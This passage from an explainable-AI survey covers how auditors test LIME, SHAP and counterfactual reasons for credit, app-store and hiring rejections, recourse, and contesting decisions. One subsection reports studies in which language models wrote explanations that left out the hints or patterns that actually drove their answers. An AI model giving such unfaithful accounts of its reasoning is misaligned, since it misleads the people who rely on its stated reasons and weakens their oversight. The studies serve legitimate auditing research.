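Fan and colleagues also checked whether explanations stay the same when the model hardly changes. They trained nearly identical forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and explained the same apps with each. Across the forests, the overlap between lists was around 0.85 for LIME and SHAP but below 0.4 for LEMNA. In one case, LORE's explanation for the 99-tree forest listed the absence of a certain command for sending text messages, while its explanation for the 100-tree forest listed the command as present. Since the app was the same, one of these explanations must have been false. An auditor could have caught the error by looking at the app, without querying the classifier.

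Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation matches the model. Fan and colleagues point out that a method that ignored the classifier and always picked the same features would look very stable. They therefore also tested whether flipping the named features changed the classifier's decision. LIME did best, and flipping enough of the features it named changed nearly every decision. For malware detection, SHAP ranked fourth of the five methods.

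This is the reverse of what Blattner and colleagues found for complex credit models, and the way the researchers used the methods may partly explain the difference. LIME builds its explanation from copies of the app with some features altered, which is close to what the flipping test does. The SHAP list that Fan and colleagues print ranks features by the size of their SHAP values, regardless of sign, so it can include features that made the app look harmless. Flipping one of those pushes the verdict further towards malware. The same way of ranking did badly in the credit study. A method's name is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are faithful, and an auditor has to test the version the organisation uses.

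In *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (2021), Shin, Aleithan and colleagues studied classifiers that predict which files in a software project contain bugs. They used data on 32 releases of nine open-source projects and explained the predictions with LIME and BreakDown, which adds up the features' contributions one after another. They varied the type of classifier, the method of balancing the training data, and the releases or projects the data came from. In their opening example, a logistic regression and a decision tree both predicted that the same file was buggy. LIME listed ten features for each prediction, but only two appeared in both lists.

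The researchers found significant inconsistency under all these variations and concluded that the methods were too unreliable for practical use. Their results do not fully support this conclusion. A logistic regression and a decision tree can produce the same decision from different features, in which case faithful explanations of the two should differ. In the credit study, the features that the better SHAP tools identified for the XGBoost model and for the larger neural network overlapped by only 30%, and Blattner and colleagues did not treat this as a fault. For an applicant, however, the reasons may depend on which of several good models the organisation happened to choose.

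Shin and colleagues also examined explanations by hand and found that none reflected the root cause of the predicted bug. This is a serious problem for a programmer who wants to fix the code, but it doesn't show that the explanations were unfaithful to the classifiers. The classifiers used measurements such as the number of lines and developers, so even a faithful explanation could name only those. Mohsen and colleagues' advice to app developers had the same weakness, since a feature can help predict an app's removal from a store without causing it.

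The 2026 credit studies in the previous section found that reasons still vary. Pratama and Tseng's SHAP and LIME lists differed mainly in the order of the features, and that order determines which four reasons go into a letter. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the leading reason often changed with the reference group.

Recent research has also questioned the tests themselves. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2025) concluded that some measures of faithfulness "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Another 2025 study doubted whether faithfulness was a sensible design goal for models of network data. Shanklin and colleagues, who cite both papers, respond that some of the conflict comes from measures that test different claims. If so, an auditor can avoid part of it by stating the claim to be tested before choosing a measure.

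### Reasons from a language model that made the decision

The language models in the previous section put another program's attributions into words. An organisation could also have a language model read the application, make the decision and write the reasons. The auditor then has no table of attributions to check, but can still change a fact in the application, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the reasons ought to mention that fact.

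Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran a test like this on multiple-choice questions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions even when it was wrong. Their written explanations systematically left out the pattern and gave other reasons.

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have the same problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a test that added hints to questions and examined the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the questions had nothing to do with credit or hiring, so a lender cannot use these figures to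 estimate how often its own system would leave out a reason. They do show that a fluent and relevant explanation is no evidence that the model used the reasons it gives.

An auditor who applies the method to real applications faces two difficulties. A language model may give different answers to the same input, so the auditor has to run each version several times and compare the rejection rates. The same fact can also appear in several places, so deleting a job-seeker's age from a form changes little if the CV still gives the year they left school.

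### Checks for an auditor, in order

The order below puts cheap checks first, and each step assumes that the earlier ones found no fault.

1. Write down what the organisation is explaining and what its reasons claim. This includes the version of the model, the threshold, the scale of the score, the reference, any groups of features and the rule for choosing the top reasons. If the organisation fixed these settings before it saw the results, it had less room to choose a convenient explanation afterwards.

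2. Run the rejected case through the model again with the values on file. If the score or the decision differs from the record, the explanation may describe a different model or different data. Check as well whether a person or a separate rule made the final decision, because the classifier's features may then not be the reasons.

3. Check the reasons against the file. Each named feature must be one that the model scored, its stated value must match the record, and it must have counted against the applicant. If the organisation uses Shapley values, they should add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

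4. Remove the named features together, then keep only those features, and record how the score changes each time. Do this for a large sample of rejected cases. Run the same test on random features and on features closely correlated with the named ones, because a fall in the score means little without something to compare it with.

5. Change the features that the letter leaves out, first one at a time and then in pairs. Look for any that would lower the score more than the named features do. In the example of the four credit factors, changing utilisation alone would reveal the missing reason. Where either of two factors is enough for a penalty, only changing both will reveal it. When features depend on each other, change them together, so that the model does not have to score an impossible applicant.

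6. Repeat the explanation with new random samples, with other references that the organisation could defend, and with a retrained version of the model. Report how often the leading reason changes and how often the set of reasons changes. If new random samples alone change the reasons, the method needs more samples. If the reference changes them, the organisation has to justify its choice. Differences after retraining call for a fresh round of the earlier checks, since the new model may really use other features.

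7. Compare the finished letter with the attributions that passed these checks. Look for reversed directions, missing reasons and figures that appear in neither the file nor the calculation. For a letter that gives a target, such as an income that would have led to approval, put that value into the model and see whether it approves the applicant.

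## Whether the reasons show an applicant what to change

The reasons in a rejection letter can match the model exactly without telling the applicant what to change. An auditor compares the reasons with the score, but an applicant who wants to succeed next time needs to know which changes within their power would reverse the decision. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a job-seeker who would have got an interview if their CV had listed the programming language Python. SHAP ranks Python below several other features because they count for more in the score, but changing those features might not get the candidate an interview.

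### True reasons that don't help

Some reasons are features that nobody can change, such as age. An unchangeable feature can also make the other reasons useless, as Cheon and colleagues show with a small invented dataset. A lender predicts repayment from whether the applicant is 60 or over and whether they have savings of at least 60,000. Among people with such savings, 30 out of 40 younger people repaid, but only 10 out of 40 older people did. The most accurate model therefore approves only younger people with such savings. If the lender told a 65-year-old that her savings were too low, she could spend years building them up and be rejected again. Her rejection is a fixed prediction, meaning that no feasible change to the inputs would reverse it.

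In other cases the applicant can change the named feature, but changing it is not enough to reverse the denial. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* analyses this for systems that apply written rules. It defines a reason as a minimal set of facts sufficient for the denial, and one applicant may have several. In one example, the applicant's family assets and the real property the applicant owns are each sufficient for a denial. An explanation that cites either is correct, but to be useful for recourse it has to name at least one changeable feature from every such set.

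The app in the invented store with a 1 on all three features also has two reasons in this sense, so its developer must add the privacy-policy link and either drop the permission or wait until the account is no longer new. A store could be sure to cover every reason by listing everything the developer can change, but that would be poor advice, so *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* also measures how precise the explanations are.

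Many notices also leave out the direction and amount of the change needed, as US credit law allows. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the direction is not always obvious. A model might learn that people with two to four years in their job are good borrowers and that people with five or more are not. An applicant who reads "length of employment" can't tell whether theirs was too short or too long. Even when the direction is clear, as with "income insufficient", the applicant doesn't know whether the shortfall is $500 or $50,000.

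### What an attribution reveals about nearby changes

A lender might hope that a large adverse attribution at least points to a promising feature to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is not so in general. Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties, both of which SHAP has:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of the reference cases.
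- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's attribution comes from its own term.

The theorem also needs two conditions. First, the model must come from a moderately rich class, meaning that models in the class can behave in different ways near the applicant while their behaviour elsewhere varies freely. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, some of the reference cases must lie outside the neighbourhood around the applicant that the analyst has chosen to examine.

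Now suppose an analyst uses the attributions to decide whether a small increase in a feature would help or hurt the applicant. Under these conditions, any rule for doing so satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule is guaranteed to output "help" when the increase would help, whatever the model. Specificity is the guaranteed rate of outputting "hurt" when the increase would hurt. No rule can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each.

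Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone and approve anyone with 50 points or more. Both give 40 points to an applicant who earns $40,000 and 70 points to the reference applicant, who earns $60,000. The attribution of income is therefore −30 at both lenders. At the first, the score rises steadily by 1.5 points per $1,000, so a raise of $7,000 gets the applicant approved. At the second, the score falls to 30 at an income of $50,000 before climbing to 70, so the same raise lowers the applicant's score. The attributions are the same because they depend only on the scores at $40,000 and $60,000, not on the scores at incomes in between.

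If the applicant knew that the model was linear, the attribution would be much more informative. If a $20,000 gap lowers the score by 30 points, each $1,000 changes it by 1.5 points, so an applicant who is 10 points short needs about $6,700 more. Notices rarely contain these numbers, but the lender has them.

The theorem means that a lender cannot rely on SHAP's mathematical properties as evidence that its advice is good. It concerns what SHAP can guarantee, so it doesn't show that the advice is bad for every complex model, or even for most. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding what the applicant needs to know, then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs to find out.

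A second impossibility result comes from *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022), which proves that for some models no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if its attributions always point from the applicant towards some case that the applicant can reach and that gets a satisfactory result. It is robust if a small change in the applicant's features never makes the attributions jump, so that similar applicants get similar reasons.

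Their example is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness, a check inspired by van Erven's attempts to get a Dutch railway card. If the person in a rejected picture is slightly lighter than the background, the quickest remedy is to lighten the person further, and if the person is slightly darker, it is to darken them. Two nearly identical pictures therefore need opposite advice, so a method whose advice varies smoothly between them must give no direction at all for some picture in between.

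This conflict does not arise with linear models or with explanations that offer several alternatives at once. In other cases, if an auditor's stability test shows that a tiny change in the file changes the leading reason, the explanation may be unreliable, or the best advice may really have changed.

### Responsiveness scores

Cheon and colleagues take the direct approach of querying the model. For each feature, they list the cases that the applicant could reach by changing that feature alone, and calculate

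responsiveness score = reachable cases that the model approves / all reachable cases

A feature with a score above 0 is responsive, meaning that the applicant can reverse the rejection by changing that feature alone. The list of reachable cases has to satisfy constraints that apply to everyone. Nobody can get younger, the number of late payments is a whole number, and a person without a savings account has no savings balance. The list also includes automatic side effects, such as an applicant getting older while waiting for a longer account history.

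In the researchers' example, the lender rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The applicant can make four changes to a single feature:

| Change | Loans | Guarantor | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay off one loan | 2 | no | 24 | approve |
| Pay off two loans | 1 | no | 24 | reject |
| Pay off three loans | 0 | no | 24 | approve |
| Find a guarantor | 3 | yes | 24 | approve |

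Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans lead to approval, so the number of loans scores 2/3. The guarantor scores 1 and age scores 0. A lender using this method would list the guarantor first and the number of loans second, and would leave out age.

The score treats all possible changes as equally likely, which they seldom are. Finding a guarantor scores 1 even if the applicant knows nobody who would agree. Cheon and colleagues regard their scores as upper bounds, because real people face constraints that the analyst doesn't know about. This holds for a score of 0, which stays 0 when further options disappear, but other scores can rise. If the applicant could afford to pay off only one loan, the score for loans would rise from 2/3 to 1.

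### Results on three credit datasets

Cheon and colleagues tested how often the usual reasons help, using three public datasets on consumer credit: heloc, published by the scoring company FICO (5,842 people), german (1,000) and givemecredit (120,268). For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on 80% of the data and used the rest to test performance. They converted the features into categories so that they could check every reachable case instead of a sample.

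The table divides the rejected applicants by what it would take to reverse the decision.

| Data | Model | One feature is enough | Only a joint change works | Fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| heloc | Random forest | 31.7% | 37.0% | 31.3% |
| heloc | XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% |
| german | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
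| german | Random forest | 48.0% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| german | XGBoost | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| givemecredit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| givemecredit | Random forest | 93.2% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| givemecredit | XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% |

These figures depend on the model as well as the applicants. On the heloc data, the logistic regression and the XGBoost model rejected almost the same share of people, 56.1% and 57.0%. But the XGBoost model left more than half of those it rejected with no way to change the result, compared with 22.2% for the logistic regression. A lender that cares about recourse can therefore improve it through its choice of model.

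The researchers then gave each rejected applicant the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They also tried versions that first removed the features nobody can change. The next table shows how often the list contained no responsive feature. The last column gives the share of applicants who had no responsive feature at all, which is the lowest rate any method could achieve.

| Data and model | LIME | SHAP | LIME, changeable features only | SHAP, changeable features only | Lowest possible |
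|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc, logistic regression | 92.7% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 59.0% |
| heloc, XGBoost | 93.2% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| german, logistic regression | 91.7% | 100.0% | 59.4% | 65.1% | 25.8% |
| german, XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 67.3% | 31.8% |
| givemecredit, logistic regression | 65.5% | 46.8% | 56.0% | 33.1% | 27.6% |
| givemecredit, XGBoost | 41.8% | 43.3% | 31.6% | 30.6% | 24.0% |

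Most of the 77.3% for SHAP in the first row is due to the model rather than the method, because 59.0% of the rejected applicants had no responsive feature to report. Among the other 41.0%, SHAP's reasons included at least one responsive feature for more than half, and LIME's did for fewer than one in five. SHAP did better on the givemecredit data, where its reasons included a responsive feature for nearly three quarters of the people who had one.

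The german data give much clearer evidence against the attribution methods. About three quarters of the applicants whom the logistic regression rejected could have succeeded by changing one feature, and SHAP did not name such a feature for any of them. Only 9 of the 36 features in these data can change, so a method that ignores this will often pick all four of its features from the other 27.

The theorem on attributions does not explain the results for logistic regression, because that model is too simple to meet the theorem's conditions. With logistic regression, the lists fail because they name features that people cannot change or whose change is too small to matter. Removing the unchangeable features solves the first problem and improved the results in every row of the table. But on the heloc data it lowered SHAP's figure only from 77.3% to 70.3%, because changing a feature may still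 not reverse the decision.

The table also somewhat understates how useful the lists are. If an applicant needs to change two features together, a letter that names the right two counts as a complete failure, although it could be useful. But a letter with one responsive feature and three useless ones counts as a success, even though the applicant cannot tell which one is responsive. On the heloc data with logistic regression, only 0.2% of the SHAP lists consisted entirely of responsive features, even after the researchers had removed features that nobody can change.

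Every list chosen by responsiveness score contained only responsive features, because the researchers built the lists that way. This is not evidence that applicants would succeed. These lists were also shorter, averaging about two features, and people with no responsive features received no list.

### Features that help only by the right amount

Cheon and colleagues repeated part of the study with the original numbers because turning features into categories hides another difficulty. They trained an XGBoost model on the givemecredit data and, for each of the 23,459 people the model rejected, sampled 500 possible changes to each changeable feature.

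One of these people was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at any utilisation below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%. Paying their cards down to 66% would have got them the loan, but paying them down further to 55% would not. Utilisation appeared in 32.3% of SHAP's lists for this model and was responsive in only 10.7% of those.

SHAP included monthly income in 48.1% of the lists, and in about a fifth of these the applicant could have reversed the decision by changing it. But sometimes only a lower income would have worked. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 would have got the loan if they had earned at least 581 less. An applicant who read only "monthly income" would naturally try to earn more.

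Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained at least one feature that was responsive, kept working once the applicant had passed a certain value, and worked in the direction people would expect. None consisted entirely of such features. These results come from a model that the researchers had not forced to follow obvious rules. A lender that required its model never to penalise lower utilisation or higher income, as Nair and colleagues recommend, would avoid both examples, though it could still reject applicants who improved too little.

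### Limits of the scores, and the duty to give reasons

Responsiveness scores consider one feature at a time, so the 36.8% of rejected heloc applicants who needed a joint change would get no advice from them. A score of 0 for every feature could mean that the applicant can't change the prediction or that they must change two features together, and the lender has to check which. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) extends the idea to any set of changes that an analyst can describe, including simultaneous changes and changes with uncertain side effects. It uses random samples to estimate the probability of reaching the desired result. In a lending example, paying money into a current account also affects the savings balance, by an amount that the analyst draws from a distribution.

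The scores also depend on what the analyst believes people can do. Cheon and colleagues assumed only constraints that nobody would dispute, so some of the people they counted as having recourse may not have had it. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose asking applicants beforehand which features they cannot change and which would be hardest to change. A raise may be realistic for one borrower but impossible for another who is caring for a sick parent. In their experiments, respecting these limits often made it considerably harder to find recommendations that would reverse the decision and still describe a realistic person. It also revealed that recourse was harder for some social groups than for others. A lender that assumes everyone can change the same things may therefore overestimate how many people its advice will help and fail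 to see which people those are.

Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation from people with fixed predictions and notifying the model's developers or a regulator instead. They argue that any list of reasons would mislead these people. In their study, SHAP's reasons for one such person included the average age of the accounts on file and the share of revolving credit in use, which both sound like things that person could improve.

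A US lender could not adopt this suggestion as it stands, because lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a rejection whether or not the applicant can change anything. For the same reason, a lender may not drop the unchangeable features from its notice or replace the principal reasons with the responsive ones. Withholding the explanation would also deny people information they might need to challenge the decision, and those with fixed predictions may have the most cause to challenge it.

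Nothing in the CFPB's comment on Regulation B, however, prevents a lender from following the principal reasons with a second list, under its own heading, of changes that would have led to approval. If no change would have, the lender could tell the applicant so. This would be unwelcome news, but it could keep someone from spending years paying down debt in the mistaken hope of being approved.

### Counterfactual explanations

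A counterfactual explanation supplies the direction and the amount that an ordinary list of features lacks. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give this example: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." The applicant had earned £30,000. To find such a statement, the lender searches for a case x′ that gets the desired score y′ and differs as little as possible from the applicant's case x. The search minimises

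λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model and d measures the distance between the two cases. The lender raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far a typical person's value is from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the feature varies a lot between people. This formula also tends to produce explanations in which only a few features change.

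The choice of distance has a large effect. The researchers showed this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the answers included earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, neither of which exists. With the distance above, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed by plausible amounts. For the Black students, the answers also included changing their race to white, which is worthless as advice but might be grounds for a challenge.

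Barocas and colleagues raise several objections to using counterfactuals as advice. The most basic is that distances in the data are a poor guide to effort. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could recommend different changes to the same person. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for that person to get a raise or wait another year. A change that looks good to the lender can also harm the applicant overall. Someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job would be unwise to stay in the old one just to lengthen an employment record.

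A counterfactual also applies to a particular model and a particular result. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so an applicant may work for a year to reach a target that no longer counts. Wachter and colleagues have proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour. Since lenders set interest rates as well as approving loans, the change needed to get an expensive loan may differ from the change needed to get a cheap one. The lender could choose to describe whichever is more profitable.

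Wachter and colleagues recommend offering applicants several counterfactuals so they can pick the one that suits their lives. Barocas and colleagues agree that this helps, but warn that enough counterfactuals would eventually reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret. Lenders are therefore more likely to offer a short list of alternatives than a tool that lets applicants try out any change they like.

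### From changed features to actions

A counterfactual specifies different feature values but not how to achieve them, and real actions often affect several features at once. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender considers income and length of employment, and its rejection letter tells an applicant to increase his income. If he takes a better-paid job, his length of employment resets to zero and the lender may reject him again. If he waits for a raise at his current job, both features improve and he needs a smaller raise than the letter stated. A letter that doesn't mention length of employment gives him no reason to prefer waiting for the raise.

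Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, work through a similar case with numbers. A lender approves a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so salary plus five times the balance comes to $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, either of which brings the total to $225,000. Suppose, though, that people in the applicant's position save 30% of their salary. A raise to $85,000 would then add $3,000 to the balance, and the total would be 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. The applicant would need a raise of about 13%, rather than the 33% given by the salary counterfactual.

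Ignoring the connection between salary and savings only makes the advice too demanding in this case, but ignoring such connections can make other advice fail. Karimi and colleagues describe a rice grower who moves to higher ground on a model's recommendation and finds that the lower temperature there cancels out the benefit. They prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if those features don't affect any others. They propose searching for the least demanding action that leads to approval once all its effects are taken into account, rather than for the nearest approved case.

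To do this, the lender needs a causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature affects the others. Wachter and colleagues had avoided one because such models are difficult to build and to explain to laypeople. They also argued that causes don't matter when an applicant uses the explanation to look for errors in the file, since correcting a wrong salary does not change the bank balance. Their argument is sound for finding errors but does not help someone planning what to do next. Karimi and colleagues' method depends on the 30% saving rate holding for this applicant. If she spends her whole raise, the balance stays at $25,000 and the lender rejects her again at $210,000.

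### Improving the score or the underlying conduct

An applicant can sometimes get a different decision without becoming any more likely to repay a loan, do a job well or produce a safe app. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) gives the example of CV keywords. Certain words may be more common in the CVs of qualified people, so a classifier learns to reward them, but adding them to a CV doesn't make anyone better at the job.

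Such words may predict the outcome without causing it, like the privacy-policy link in the study of removed Android apps. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) therefore proposes recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome. Under certain assumptions, limiting the advice to features that cause the outcome is enough to ensure this. A lender could recommend paying off an expensive loan, which leaves the borrower with more money each month, but not a change that only makes the file resemble those of people who repay.

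*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) compares three kinds of advice. Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change in the features that would change the decision, causal recourse gives actions that will get the applicant accepted, and improvement-focused recourse gives actions that will make the applicant meet the real goal, such as repaying a loan. An applicant might prefer causal recourse because it can be easier to follow. But advice that only improves the score may not work for long. If many people follow it, the feature they change stops predicting repayment, and the lender has to retrain the model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes the resulting advice as "moving goalposts". It proposes designing the model and the advice together, and finds in theory and in experiments that advice based on causes reduces the incentive to game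 the system and makes the predictions more accurate.

Improvement-focused advice disadvantages applicants whom the classifier misjudged. Someone who would have repaid the loan anyway has nothing to improve, so the fairest recommendation may be the easiest change that would reverse the rejection. Such advice also requires the lender to know what causes people to repay, which is harder to determine than what predicts repayment.

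### What the rejected developer should do

The invented store rejects apps with a risk of 2 or more, and the rejected app has a risk of 3. The table compares the app's Shapley values with the effect of changing each feature alone. The three reference apps are the accepted ones used earlier, with their values for P, N and S in brackets.

| Feature | Value against (0, 0, 0) | Value against (0, 1, 0) | Value against (0, 0, 1) | Result of changing it alone |
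|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-policy link (P) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Removing the link raises the risk to 6 |
| New account (N) | 2 | 0 | 3 | Risk 0, accepted, but only after a wait |
| Permission to read text messages (S) | 1 | 2 | 0 | Risk 1, accepted |

Dropping the permission reverses the rejection and may take only minutes. But two of the three references rank the account's newness as the top reason, and one of those two gives the permission no weight. A developer who received only the top reason from either would probably wait for the account to age but wouldn't know how long, because the letter would not include the age at which an account stops being new.

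The account's responsiveness score depends on whether waiting counts as a change. It is 1 if the developer can wait and 0 if the app has to come out now. The permission scores 1 either way, since the only possible change to it leads to acceptance. The permission therefore belongs on the list in both cases, which is a clear advantage over the Shapley values for a developer who wants to know what to do.

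Whether a developer can follow the advice still depends on what the app is for. If it backs up text messages, the developer cannot drop the permission without giving up the product. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* excludes such changes from recourse because they amount to asking for something else. The developer can then only wait or, if the store allows it, publish through a partner's older account. Using that account would lower the risk score without making the app safer. A developer could also drop the permission to get accepted and add it back in an update, and the store would then gain nothing from its advice.

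For any other app, the store could write: "Remove the request to read text messages and keep the privacy-policy link. Your app's risk will then be 1, and we will accept it." The message should mention the link, even though it played no part in the rejection. If the developer removed the request but broke the link, the risk would be 4 and the store would reject the app again.

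## Whether the reasons help an applicant contest the decision

An applicant who follows advice on what to change accepts the decision, but one who thinks it was wrong has to find the fault in it, often with only the rejection letter to go on. According to recent work, the reasons in that letter matter less in a challenge than the applicant's own file, though many writers on explainable AI have assumed that the reasons will help.

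### Comparing the model's reasons with common sense

The usual argument is that people can compare a model's reasons with what they know about the world. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, discuss a model trained to predict complications from pneumonia, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about the two diseases can see that something is wrong. The asthma patients in the data really had done better, but only because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got faster treatment. LIME also showed that a classifier for telling wolves from huskies relied mainly on snow in the background of the photographs.

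A rejected applicant might catch a mistake in the same way. If a lender's reasons imply that she asked for too small a loan, she has cause to be suspicious.

Selbst and Barocas value this kind of intuition but trust it only partly, because people dismiss true patterns that are unfamiliar and accept false ones that fit their beliefs. While writing about the wolves, the two scholars found they disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow, so they would probably have found the story convincing with either animal there. Intuition also doesn't help people judge a pattern that is merely strange. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser instead of using their computer's default one stayed longer in their jobs. A job-seeker turned down for using the default browser would find the reason absurd, but the pattern could still be true, and companies use machine learning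 partly to find patterns that nobody would have guessed.

Selbst and Barocas want to judge whether a model's rules are justified by using records of how its developers built it, including the outcome they chose to predict, the constraints they worked under and the way staff use the score. They suggest publishing these records or making them available in a lawsuit. An individual applicant will rarely see them before going to court.

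### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues make a more damaging objection. Even if the applicant's intuition is correct, a conflict between it and a standard explanation shows at most that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case. They rank what an applicant might establish, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| What the applicant establishes | Name in the paper |
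|---|---|
| The applicant would have repaid | Normative contestability |
| The applicant's true features put the probability of repayment above the threshold | Epistemic contestability |
| The model makes a wrong decision about some case with similar features | Somewhere contestability |
| The model's probability is off for some case with similar features | Somewhere inaccuracy |

Freiesleben and colleagues pair three common expectations about decisions with three explanation methods whose results can conflict with them. People expect similar applicants to get the same decision, but a counterfactual can reveal a similar applicant who would get a different one. They expect some features to work in one direction, but a LIME weight can have the opposite sign. They also regard certain facts as sufficient for a decision, which can conflict with an anchor, a set of conditions under which the model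 nearly always makes the same decision in cases near the applicant's.

In one illustration, a decision tree trained on the old German credit data rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. If a larger loan is never safer, one of these decisions must be wrong. But the mistake could be the hypothetical approval rather than the actual rejection, and the lender could remove the inconsistency by refusing both. The tree was also a poor model. It was right in about 68% of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%.

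The theorem on counterfactuals generalizes this point. If an applicant and their counterfactual are less than a distance ε apart and ought to get the same decision, then the model makes a wrong decision somewhere within ε of the applicant. This is because the model decides the two cases differently when the correct decision is the same for both, so it is wrong about exactly one of them, though the proof doesn't determine which.

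The applicant can be the one the model got right, as this counterexample shows. Let each person have a single feature x between 0 and 1, and let their true probability of repayment equal x. The bank approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. Its model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so the bank approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75. Let ε be 0.1.

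| Case | True probability | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant, x = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | reject | reject |
| Counterfactual, x = 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | approve | reject |
| Second applicant, x = 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | reject | approve |
| Counterfactual, x = 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.52 | approve | approve |

The first two rows follow the paper, except that the paper's counterfactual is 0.25, exactly on the threshold. The other two rows add an applicant for comparison. Both applicants get the same estimate, and both could point to someone only 0.06 away whom the model would approve. Yet only the second applicant's rejection was a mistake. The second applicant might also complain that the model favors a person with a lower value, but that again wouldn't show which of the two decisions is the mistake.

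LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. In this example, LIME gives x a weight of −2 for a person at x = 0.6, although a higher x makes repayment more likely. The estimates nearby are wrong (0.9 instead of 0.55 at x = 0.55, for example), but every decision within 0.1 of this person is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues expect even less of a Shapley method that compares applicants with counterfactuals. That method relies heavily on predictions for cases far from the applicant, so it can't reliably detect even a nearby inaccuracy.

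A conflict can still be useful despite these results. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to start a review, and a loan that is rated safer when it grows by 38 deserves one. However, most models make errors somewhere near most people, so a bank that reviewed every conflict of this kind would have a great many cases.

Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who challenges the output of LIME or SHAP is challenging an approximation of the model, built by a different procedure, and not the model itself. This is a fair description of LIME but overstated for Shapley values, which analysts can calculate exactly for a small model. Leonelli proposes that institutions write down the variables and their dependencies in a probabilistic network before any decision, then use that network for the reasoning, so that an applicant could dispute a particular link. The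 proposal concerns systems built around language models, and Leonelli acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably translate an applicant's documents into the network's variables.

### Evidence that could justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself.

The first is predictive multiplicity, which is disagreement about one case among models that perform about equally well overall. Suppose a bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random seed, and 70 of them reject an applicant while 30 approve her. If rejection is the correct decision, 30 models are wrong about her. If approval is correct, 70 are. In general,

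chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong ≥ min(share that approve, share that reject)

This bound assumes that the data on file are correct and that the bank's own model was in effect a random draw from the set. A bank with a good reason to prefer its model could dispute the second assumption. The bank should draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's data, because otherwise it could choose a set that agrees with its decision.

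The 30% bound describes the draw of a model, not the chance that this applicant's rejection was wrong. If rejection was correct, the bank happened to use one of the 70 models that got her right. The bound does show that her result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to review her case but does not prove that she should have the loan. Even if all the models had agreed, the bank could still be wrong, because they could all have learned the same mistake from the same records.

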